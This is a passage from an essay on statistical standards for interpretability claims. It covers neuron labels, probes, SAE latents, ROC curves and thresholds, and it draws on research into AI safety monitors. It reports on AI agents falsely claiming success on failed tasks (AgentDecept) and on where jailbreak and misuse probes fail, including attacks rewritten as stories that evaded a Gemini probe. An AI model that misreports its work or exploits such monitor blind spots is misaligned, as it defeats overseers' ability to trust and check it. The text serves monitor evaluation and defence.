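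They also measured what percentage of a class's images rank above every image from any other class. The best unit scored only 8%, again for Monarchs. This test is very harsh because a single high-ranking negative out of 720,000 decides the result. A photograph of a Monarch sitting on a daisy, labeled "daisy", could ruin a perfect detector's score.

The main fault in calling fc6.1199 a Monarch detector was therefore the cutoff. The top 60 images showed what the strongest activations mean, but the word "detector" suggested that the other activations mean the same thing. Criticism of the label also used a misleading term. It gave a "false alarm rate" of 99%, but that term usually means the false positive rate, which for this unit is at most 12% at the best cutoff.

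Network Dissection's detectors don't do well on the top-60 test either. Gale and colleagues took the highest-scoring "bus" unit from each of three networks and found precisions of 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The comparison is a little unfair, because Network Dissection counts a bus anywhere in a scene, whereas ImageNet has only one label per photograph. But a unit can pass the 0.04 standard with a precision of 0.08, so we shouldn't expect nearly all the images that activate it most strongly to show buses. Here too, the cutoff was too lenient to justify the word "detector".

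### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five chosen for their high activations and five at random. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

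The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar text. But over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, they account for most of what strongly activates their neurons.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations. They treated each as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every word or phrase that fits the explanation, and on nothing else. To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each in a sentence. To look for false positives, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each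 fit the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, a neuron was on for 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation (sensitivity), and 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation (precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two names, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. The average F1 was 0.56, so GPT-4's explanations did far better than explanations paired with random neurons, which scored 0.00.

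The errors were often strange. The "days of the week" neuron was on for "Wednesday" but off for "Thursday". A neuron for colour words was on for violet and pink but not magenta, and one for reflexive pronouns was on for "themselves" but not "herself".

Some of the errors might come from placing the cutoff at zero, which has no special meaning for many neurons. The first two rows below test this, because Huang and colleagues also fitted linear probes, and a probe on a single neuron can do little except move the cutoff or reverse the neuron's direction.

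| Detector | F1, neurons matching the explanation | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, cutoff at zero | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| One neuron, probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Two neurons, probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Four neurons, probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Sixteen neurons, probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Fitting the cutoff raised F1 by only 0.04, so most of the errors seem to have another cause. A better cutoff for F1 might exist, because the researchers trained the probe to maximise a different quantity, but it would have to raise F1 much more to make these explanations reliable. The cutoff matters more in the comparison with random neurons. The advantage over them fell from 0.56 to 0.31 with one neuron and to 0.04 with sixteen, because a probe can extract some information about a concept from almost any group of neurons.

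The larger fault was that GPT-4's scores came from top-and-random sampling, which seldom included the phrases that would expose a mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is on only for "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts would hardly ever include "2001", so the explanation could get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues asked for phrases that fit the explanation, which ensured that the test would include "2001".

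Among the 300 explanations, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. Every explanation in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and such a small range makes a low correlation likely even if the score distinguishes good explanations from terrible ones. The result therefore shows only that the score doesn't help to choose among the highest-scoring explanations.

The new test also has sampling problems. Its sensitivity weights every listed phrase equally, although some appear far more often than others in ordinary text. Its precision includes the 20 phrases written to fit the explanation, which are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. If the activating phrases from the text search are typical, precision on ordinary text is probably below 0.50.

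The wording of the explanations also caused some of the errors, though it is hard to say how many. Bills and colleagues had noticed that explanations tended to be too broad. If the "days of the week" neuron actually detects Wednesday, a narrower label would remove many of its misses. Other explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full set contain "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, so vagueness probably explains fewer of the errors they counted than overly broad wording does.

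Huang and colleagues also tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers. In one kind of test, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced neurons' activations with those from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match that prompt. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones, with numbers the only exception. Neurons chosen because their activations were high on the relevant words and low on other words had much more effect, although it still took hundreds of them to change the model's behaviour.

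These checks are not yet routine. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations of neuron explanations still test only whether the explanation matches the inputs that activate the neuron most.

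## Probes and the thresholds they are given

The probes used to check GPT-4's explanations read one neuron or a small group. Most probes read a model's whole internal state at some layer, which is thousands of numbers. They still produce one number per input, and someone has to choose a cutoff.

### From labelled texts to a decision

To train a linear probe, researchers label texts 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they don't, run the model on each text, and record its internal state x. The probe computes z = w·x + b and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

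p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a positive and −log(1 − p) for a negative. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A positive scored at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one scored at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Researchers usually also penalise large weights to stop the probe from fitting quirks of a small training set.

A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules, such as taking the last token's score, the average or the maximum. They chose an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

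The probe flags a text if p exceeds a threshold τ. Many classifiers set τ to 0.5 by default, but this may not suit a particular use, because the training loss weights misses and false alarms equally and the scores depend on the proportion of positives in the training data.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, but not whether its scores are calibrated. If a probe is calibrated, 80% of the inputs it scores at about 0.8 contain the concept. The threshold determines which errors the probe makes.

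A probe can rank inputs perfectly and still misclassify half of them. Suppose its values of z are between 1 and 2 on positives and between −2 and −1 on negatives. With the threshold at p = 0.5, which is z = 0, it makes no mistakes. Now suppose every z is 3 higher on a new kind of text, perhaps because the texts are more formal. Negatives then have p between 0.73 and 0.88, and positives have p above 0.98. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe labels every input positive, so it is wrong half the time if positives and negatives are equally common. Moving the threshold to p = 0.95 would correct every error.

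Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. If 10% of inputs contain the concept, a probe that gives every input a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being positive on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. If only 1% of real traffic is positive, and the positives and negatives otherwise resemble those in the test set, the same score means a chance of about 4%. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly scored conversations too low compared with GPT-4o's labels, by amounts that varied between datasets. Half the conversations in those datasets were high-stakes. The same scores could well be too high in ordinary traffic, where few conversations are high-stakes.

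The best threshold can vary just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training and found the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On the pooled data, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85.

### Comparing probes with SAE latents

AUROC can be used to compare a probe with an SAE latent without choosing a threshold for either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. The ordinary probes took Gemma-2-9B's internal state on the last token as input, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples.

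Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUROC on test data, to avoid rewarding a method for a lucky test score. They did this once with five kinds of ordinary probe and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when positives made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, although the researchers had expected them to help more in difficult conditions. The second result concerns how well probes learn from unbalanced data, not how many false alarms they raise when positives are rare. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training data, and they often did worse on eight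 tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. They trained a linear probe on one set of prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the new prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and some contained instructions that made a harmful-looking prompt harmless. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts.

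The best single SAE latent did worse than the full probe. Training the SAE further on chat data helped considerably but did not close the gap. Using five or more latents nearly closed it. These small groups did almost perfectly on familiar data but transferred less well than the full probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Some of the relevant information also seems to be missing from the SAE, because a probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction of the model's state scored 0.002 lower than an ordinary probe on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the new prompts.

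Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. His objection is a fair argument against judging SAEs in general by these results, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that no single latent tested detected harmful intent as well as the probe did. SAEs also helped the probe, because the researchers used latents to find accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts and removed those differences before the comparison.

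*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, as well as hard negatives that used related words in a different sense. The table gives AUROCs averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average internal states on positives and negatives | 0.942 |
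| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent with the best AUROC on 144 labelled training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent that the label came from | 0.695 |

Using labelled examples to choose a latent, instead of relying on its published label, raised the AUROC by 0.22 and removed most of the gap. So in many cases the SAE had a latent that detected the concept reasonably well, but it wasn't the one labelled with that concept. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) narrowed the gap further with a method that divides a model's internal states into regions and uses the same labelled texts to pick one region per concept. On one of the four layers, this method reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.946 for the linear probe and 0.911 for the best SAE latent.

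The word-count result makes all these scores less impressive. The word-count classifier uses none of the model's internals, yet it did about as well as the best SAE latent and scored only 0.026 below the linear probe. The generated texts probably contain telltale words, so an AUROC of 0.94 here is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

A stronger baseline can also remove an apparent advantage for SAEs. Using each SAE latent's highest activation across a text sometimes beat probes that read only the last token. But according to Smith and colleagues' account of the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, it did not consistently beat attention probes, which also read every token.

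### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC says surprisingly little about performance at a strict threshold. If sensitivity is s at a false positive rate of f, the ROC curve cannot be higher than s anywhere to the left of that point. The area missing above the curve is therefore at least f(1 − s), which gives

s ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a sensitivity of at least 90% at a 1% false positive rate on the same data, but with an AUROC of 0.99 or below, the sensitivity at that rate could be zero.

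McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or financial advice, had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on six datasets unlike its training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They conclude that the probe could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could be a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. The 43% is uncertain because one of the six datasets has only 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes, and a single false alarm there produces a false positive rate of 2.3%.

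Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a larger contrast for a probe that detects false claims by AI agents. The agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and sometimes reported success when the task had failed. The researchers fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's internal state, so the probe measures how GLM represents the text, not the agent's own internal state. They set thresholds on neutral turns and tested the probe on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts from Gemini models.

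| False positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The probe performed far worse at 1% than the AUROC of 0.979 or the last row alone would suggest. The last row also overstates the probe's performance, because the false positive rate is measured per turn and the sensitivity per transcript. Transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 5% false positive rate per turn would flag 56% of honest 16-turn transcripts. Even if errors cluster, the rate per transcript is probably well above 5%.

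### Thresholds on other people's prompts

A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on one set of negatives may not give it on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on jailbreak detectors. They trained linear probes on four chat models and set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted false positives on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

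| Model | ToxicChat false positives | WildChat false positives | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks caught after resetting the threshold on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | 40% |

The eight false positive rates were between two and a half and five times the intended 5%. Estimating the threshold from only 200 prompts could by chance give a rate as high as about 9%, but all eight were higher. A more likely cause is that the probes were trained with other Dolly prompts among their negatives. The probes gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so the threshold that flagged 5% of them was too low for prompts from other sources.

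Resetting the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate back to 3–5%, but the probes then missed many jailbreaks. With a 1% false positive target, the Llama-2 probe caught 36% of jailbreaks, although its average AUROC was 0.95.

Moving a probe from one language model to another can cause similar problems. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate fell from 82% to 55% on one dataset when probes moved between models. This fragility was less visible in the AUROC.

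### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports findings that were used to deploy probes for cyberattack requests in Google's Gemini. The paper chooses each threshold by minimising a weighted error rate on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. It then tests the probes on different data, including very long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to a short request.

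| How the probe combines tokens | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

Averaging scores dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, while taking the maximum makes a high score more likely as the prompt gets longer. Length had much less effect on the design in the last row, which the researchers selected for further tests. That design still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so no single error rate describes its performance.

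*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe built into the software that runs a language model. The probe scores every token and raises an alarm at the first one above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to limit false alarms to 5% on benign traces that they describe as challenging, so that figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, which could be much lower.

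Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. If 100 of a million conversations involve misuse, a 1% false positive rate gives about 10,000 false alarms, however high the AUROC is.

A better ranking helps only if the operator uses it to set a stricter threshold. If the probe caught 43 of the 100 cases, it would need a false positive rate of 0.0043% for half its alarms to be correct. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 500 prompts from each collection of real users' prompts, which is enough to study a 5% rate but far too few to study a rate of 0.0043%.

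Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the system does with them. Blocking 10,000 innocent users would be a serious failure, but sending 1% of conversations to a slower and more accurate classifier may take little compute. The Gemini researchers found that using a probe and passing about 8% of prompts on to a language model gave fewer weighted errors than using either alone, though the uncertainty was large. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, only 100 would remain. That rate is optimistic, since conversations that a probe wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the second classifier too.

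### Why a monitor needs both a threshold and a curve

A monitor has to either flag a conversation or leave it alone, so its operator needs a threshold and can't rely on an ROC curve alone. This is a good reason to report performance at a threshold, provided that the researchers choose the threshold on data they use for neither training nor testing. That data should come from the traffic the monitor will face.

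In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), researchers repeatedly split 250 safe prompts in half, set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on one half and tested it on the other. The rate on the second half was near 5% for every method, as expected when both halves come from the same population. The methods differed in how many unsafe prompts they caught. Among the probes moved from another model, the best caught 81% and the worst 6%. Fixing the false positive rate made this comparison fair, but the rate would not be guaranteed to hold if what users ask later changed.

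Publishing the curve as well lets operators with different tolerances choose their own threshold. It also helps explain why a detector failed. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe caught none at the 5% threshold, and a detector called MTK, which compares prompts with stored examples, caught 0.2%. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.59, which means it barely separated these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, so no acceptable threshold would have worked. MTK's AUROC was 0.92, because it ranked the jailbreaks above most ordinary prompts, but they still fell below the cutoff.

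On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. That difference would matter to an operator who could tolerate two more false alarms per hundred prompts, but neither the AUROC nor the result at the chosen threshold would show it.

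## A complete report on one feature

Researchers often find an SAE latent for a concept by scoring thousands of latents and keeping the best. That search raises the winning score. Suppose a researcher tests 16,384 features on 50 positives and 50 negatives, and none of the features has anything to do with the concept. Each AUROC will still differ from 0.5 by chance. If there are no ties, its standard deviation is

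√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Here that is √(101/30,000), or 0.058. The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about four standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless feature will have an AUROC near 0.73. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, it would be near 0.57. Latents that are usually zero vary less, because ties pull their scores towards 0.5. If every latent were on for 5% of inputs, the best of them would score about 0.6 with 50 of each.

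### Fresh data and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is to score the top-scoring feature again on data not used in the search. A feature that came first by luck will then score about 0.5. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did this for a model that processes light signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctic ice. One of their SAE's 1,024 latents seemed to detect bright events with few noise-prone signals. Its AUROC was 0.913 on the data they searched and 0.911 on separate data. Each set had tens of thousands of events, so luck could have added very little to the first score.

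Testing on fresh data doesn't rule out other explanations. When the researchers compared only events with similar brightness, direction and numbers of light pulses, the AUROC fell to 0.787 under the strictest matching. The comparison also covered only the extremes, leaving out events with a middling share of noise-prone signals. The researchers then trained three more SAEs from different random starting points. A similar latent appeared in all three and passed every test in two of them.

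Researchers with no data to hold out can measure how much the search inflates the best score. They shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search, and record the best score, and they do this hundreds of times. The best score on the real labels has to beat nearly all of these. Comparing the winner only with its own scores under shuffled labels wouldn't account for the search. *Excess Separability* (2026) takes the best result over a model's layers for each shuffle, and *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) takes the best of 64 AUROCs. The latter also shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe can't pass just by responding to length.

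The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that matched or beat the real score) / (1 + the number of shuffles). With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005, so *Unread or Unenforced?* takes a reported 0.005 to mean only that no shuffle reached the real score.

Pomerants and colleagues searched in the other direction, choosing the best of many concepts for each neuron. Their baseline replaces each concept with a random set of tokens of the same size and keeps the neuron's highest AUROC. This accounts for the search, but it may be too lenient for the concept "inside a repeat", because repeats are runs of neighbouring tokens, which tend to have similar activations, while the random tokens are scattered.

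### Controlling false discoveries

Sometimes researchers want a list of features instead of the single best one. If they kept every feature with a p-value below 0.05, they would keep about 819 of 16,384 useless features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average share of useless features on the list at or below a chosen level q, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most q × k/m, and keeps the first k features.

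*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) used this procedure with q = 5% to find SAE latents that detect hazardous proteins, such as toxins, in a protein design model. In one layer, about 340 of 12,288 latents passed, so perhaps 17 of them are false positives. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.819 in the results section (0.84 in the abstract). With 275 hazardous and 275 non-hazardous proteins, chance alone would produce a best AUROC of only about 0.6, so the association is almost certainly real.

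But many of the 340 latents could be poor detectors. To pass, a latent needed a p-value of at most 0.05 × 340/12,288, or 0.0014. With this much data, an AUROC of about 0.58 is enough to meet that cutoff. The procedure controls how many latents on the list have no association with the concept, but it doesn't require the associations to be strong.

The p-values also treat proteins as independent, although many belong to families. When Yu and Olson kept related proteins together, so that they never tested a probe on close relatives of its training examples, their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.817. The results for single latents are probably too optimistic for the same reason.

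Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to control false discoveries when searching for latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. For each latent, the method generates a fake one with the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives all the real and fake latents. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its weight minus the size of its fake's weight.

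For a useless latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W at or above t. The method uses the lowest t at which this estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of latents with W at or above t. Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 latents this way, so at most 11 had W at or below −t.

The 10% limit depends on how realistic the fakes are. Enkhbayar generated them from bell curves, which are a poor fit for latents with many zeros. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a latent adds information to the other 511, so it could reject a good detector of praise because another latent detects praise equally well. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, which probably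 excludes most latents for rare concepts.

### Comparing a latent with random directions

A latent can pass all these tests even if training the SAE contributed little to it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs on common benchmarks with SAEs trained while some of their parts were held at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the facts a model gives. Each comparison seems to use the restricted SAE that did best on that test.

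The random encoder is the most relevant restriction for claims about detection, because the encoder determines when each latent is on and the other restricted SAEs could still learn theirs. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent classified texts with an accuracy of 0.72 in the ordinary SAE and 0.64 in the SAE with a random encoder. Chance is 0.50, so the SAE with a random encoder achieved more than 60% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over chance. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons with restricted ones, so training did help. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that, for almost any common concept, a set of 73,728 random directions will include some that match it moderately well.

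A report on a latent should include the best score from an equally large search among random directions. This takes little compute, because the researcher can multiply the stored internal states by random vectors without training anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes trained on BERT, an older language model, with probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words a text contains, and that is often enough to tell praise from complaint. The result undermines the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment. The probes may still detect sentiment, since even a probe on a random network can rank favourable reviews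 above hostile ones.

### Confidence intervals by document

Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens contain less information than 10,000 independent observations. If each document contributes m tokens and the correlation between tokens in the same document is ρ, then N tokens contain roughly as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 documents of 100 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 920 independent tokens. An interval calculated as if all 10,000 tokens were independent would be less than a third of the proper width.

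A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the AUROC without estimating the correlation between tokens in the same document. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the tokens of each one, and recomputes the AUROC. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*Beyond Gate Weights* (2026), a study of kidney cancer classification, resamples patients to get intervals for AUROC and average precision. It states that these intervals leave out the uncertainty from training the model and selecting features. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026), which studies medical audio, resamples training runs as well as participants, which accounts for part of that uncertainty. For an SAE latent, the equivalent is to retrain the SAE and look for a similar latent, as Bonnet-Guerrini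 and colleagues did.

Shuffling has to keep the same groups intact. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which predicts facts about readers from their eye movements, shuffles the labels of whole participants when each participant has only one label. Similarly, if a label applies to a whole document, the researcher should give all the document's tokens the same shuffled label.

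### Cutoffs tuned on the test data

Trying every cutoff on the test data and reporting the best result is also a search. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a useless feature has an average separation score (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) of about 0.12 at its best cutoff, which gives it an apparent accuracy of 56%. If the researcher also picks the best of 16,384 useless features, the winner scores about 0.44, an apparent accuracy of 72%.

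More data reduces the inflation, but choosing the cutoff on separate data removes it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fixed their rules in advance and retested each candidate "without reselection or threshold tuning".

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to report on an SAE latent that seems to detect threats, meaning passages in which the writer threatens to harm the reader. Each 100-token passage counts once, and its activation is the latent's highest value on any of its tokens. The researcher chose the latent and three cutoffs using earlier data, then collected new passages, each from a different document. The new passages comprise 200 threats, 2,000 random passages without threats, and 200 near-misses, such as news reports about threats and jokes like "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending".

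| Cutoff | Threats above it | Near-misses above it | Random passages above it | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 (75%) | 70 (35%) | 40 (2%) | 22% |
| 2 | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) | 6 (0.3%) | 51% |
| 5 | 60 (30%) | 4 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 88% |

The three cutoffs give three points on each ROC curve. Joining them with straight lines, and adding the corners, divides the area under the curve into strips. The area of each strip is its width times its average height. Against near-misses, this gives

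0.02 × 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.675 + 0.65 × 0.875 = 0.77

The last strip is exact because the passages it covers all tie at an activation of zero. The others are approximations, and the full activations could give any value from 0.73 to 0.80.

The same calculation gives 0.87 against random text. A latent that is on for 75% of positives cannot score above 0.875, so nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from threats where the latent is off. The 95% intervals are about 0.72 to 0.81 against near-misses and 0.84 to 0.90 against random text.

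The precision column assumes that 1% of passages contain threats, and that 2% of the negatives are near-misses and 98% are random text. At a cutoff of 2, the false positive rate is then 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 0.3%, or 0.594%. In a million passages, the latent would exceed the cutoff on 6,000 threats and about 5,880 other passages, a precision of 51%. About half of the false positives would be near-misses.

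The 88% in the last row is the least certain figure because it depends on finding no false alarms among 2,000 random passages. A single false alarm would have lowered the precision to 77%.

These figures support this claim: "This latent detects threats in 100-token passages, with an AUROC of 0.77 against near-misses and 0.87 against random text."

These results don't support the claim "When this latent is active, the passage contains a threat." With the cutoff at zero, that claim would be wrong 78% of the time at the assumed base rate. The results also don't support "The model uses this latent to recognise threats", because the researcher never changed the latent's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

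### What to publish

A report on one feature should include:

- a definition of the concept that settles borderline cases, such as jokes
- the counting unit, and how the activations of several tokens become one number
- the positive set and each negative set, with their sources, sizes and labelling methods
- a histogram of activations for each set, including the share that are exactly zero
- an ROC curve against each negative set, with intervals from resampling documents and the number of features searched
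- the base rate and the mix of negatives behind any precision figure
- any threshold, with how the researcher chose it and on what data

A plain activation rate is sometimes enough. Researchers looking for hypotheses can use it to decide which features to examine, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its standards. The rate is also the right measure for claims about the rate itself, such as a claim that a latent is never on, and for systems that only use whether a latent is on or off.

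Firing rates are also enough when they separate positives from negatives almost completely. If a latent is on for 95% of positives and 0.1% of well-chosen hard negatives, its AUROC must be between 0.974 and 0.975, however strong the individual activations are. The researcher still has to report both rates and describe the negatives.
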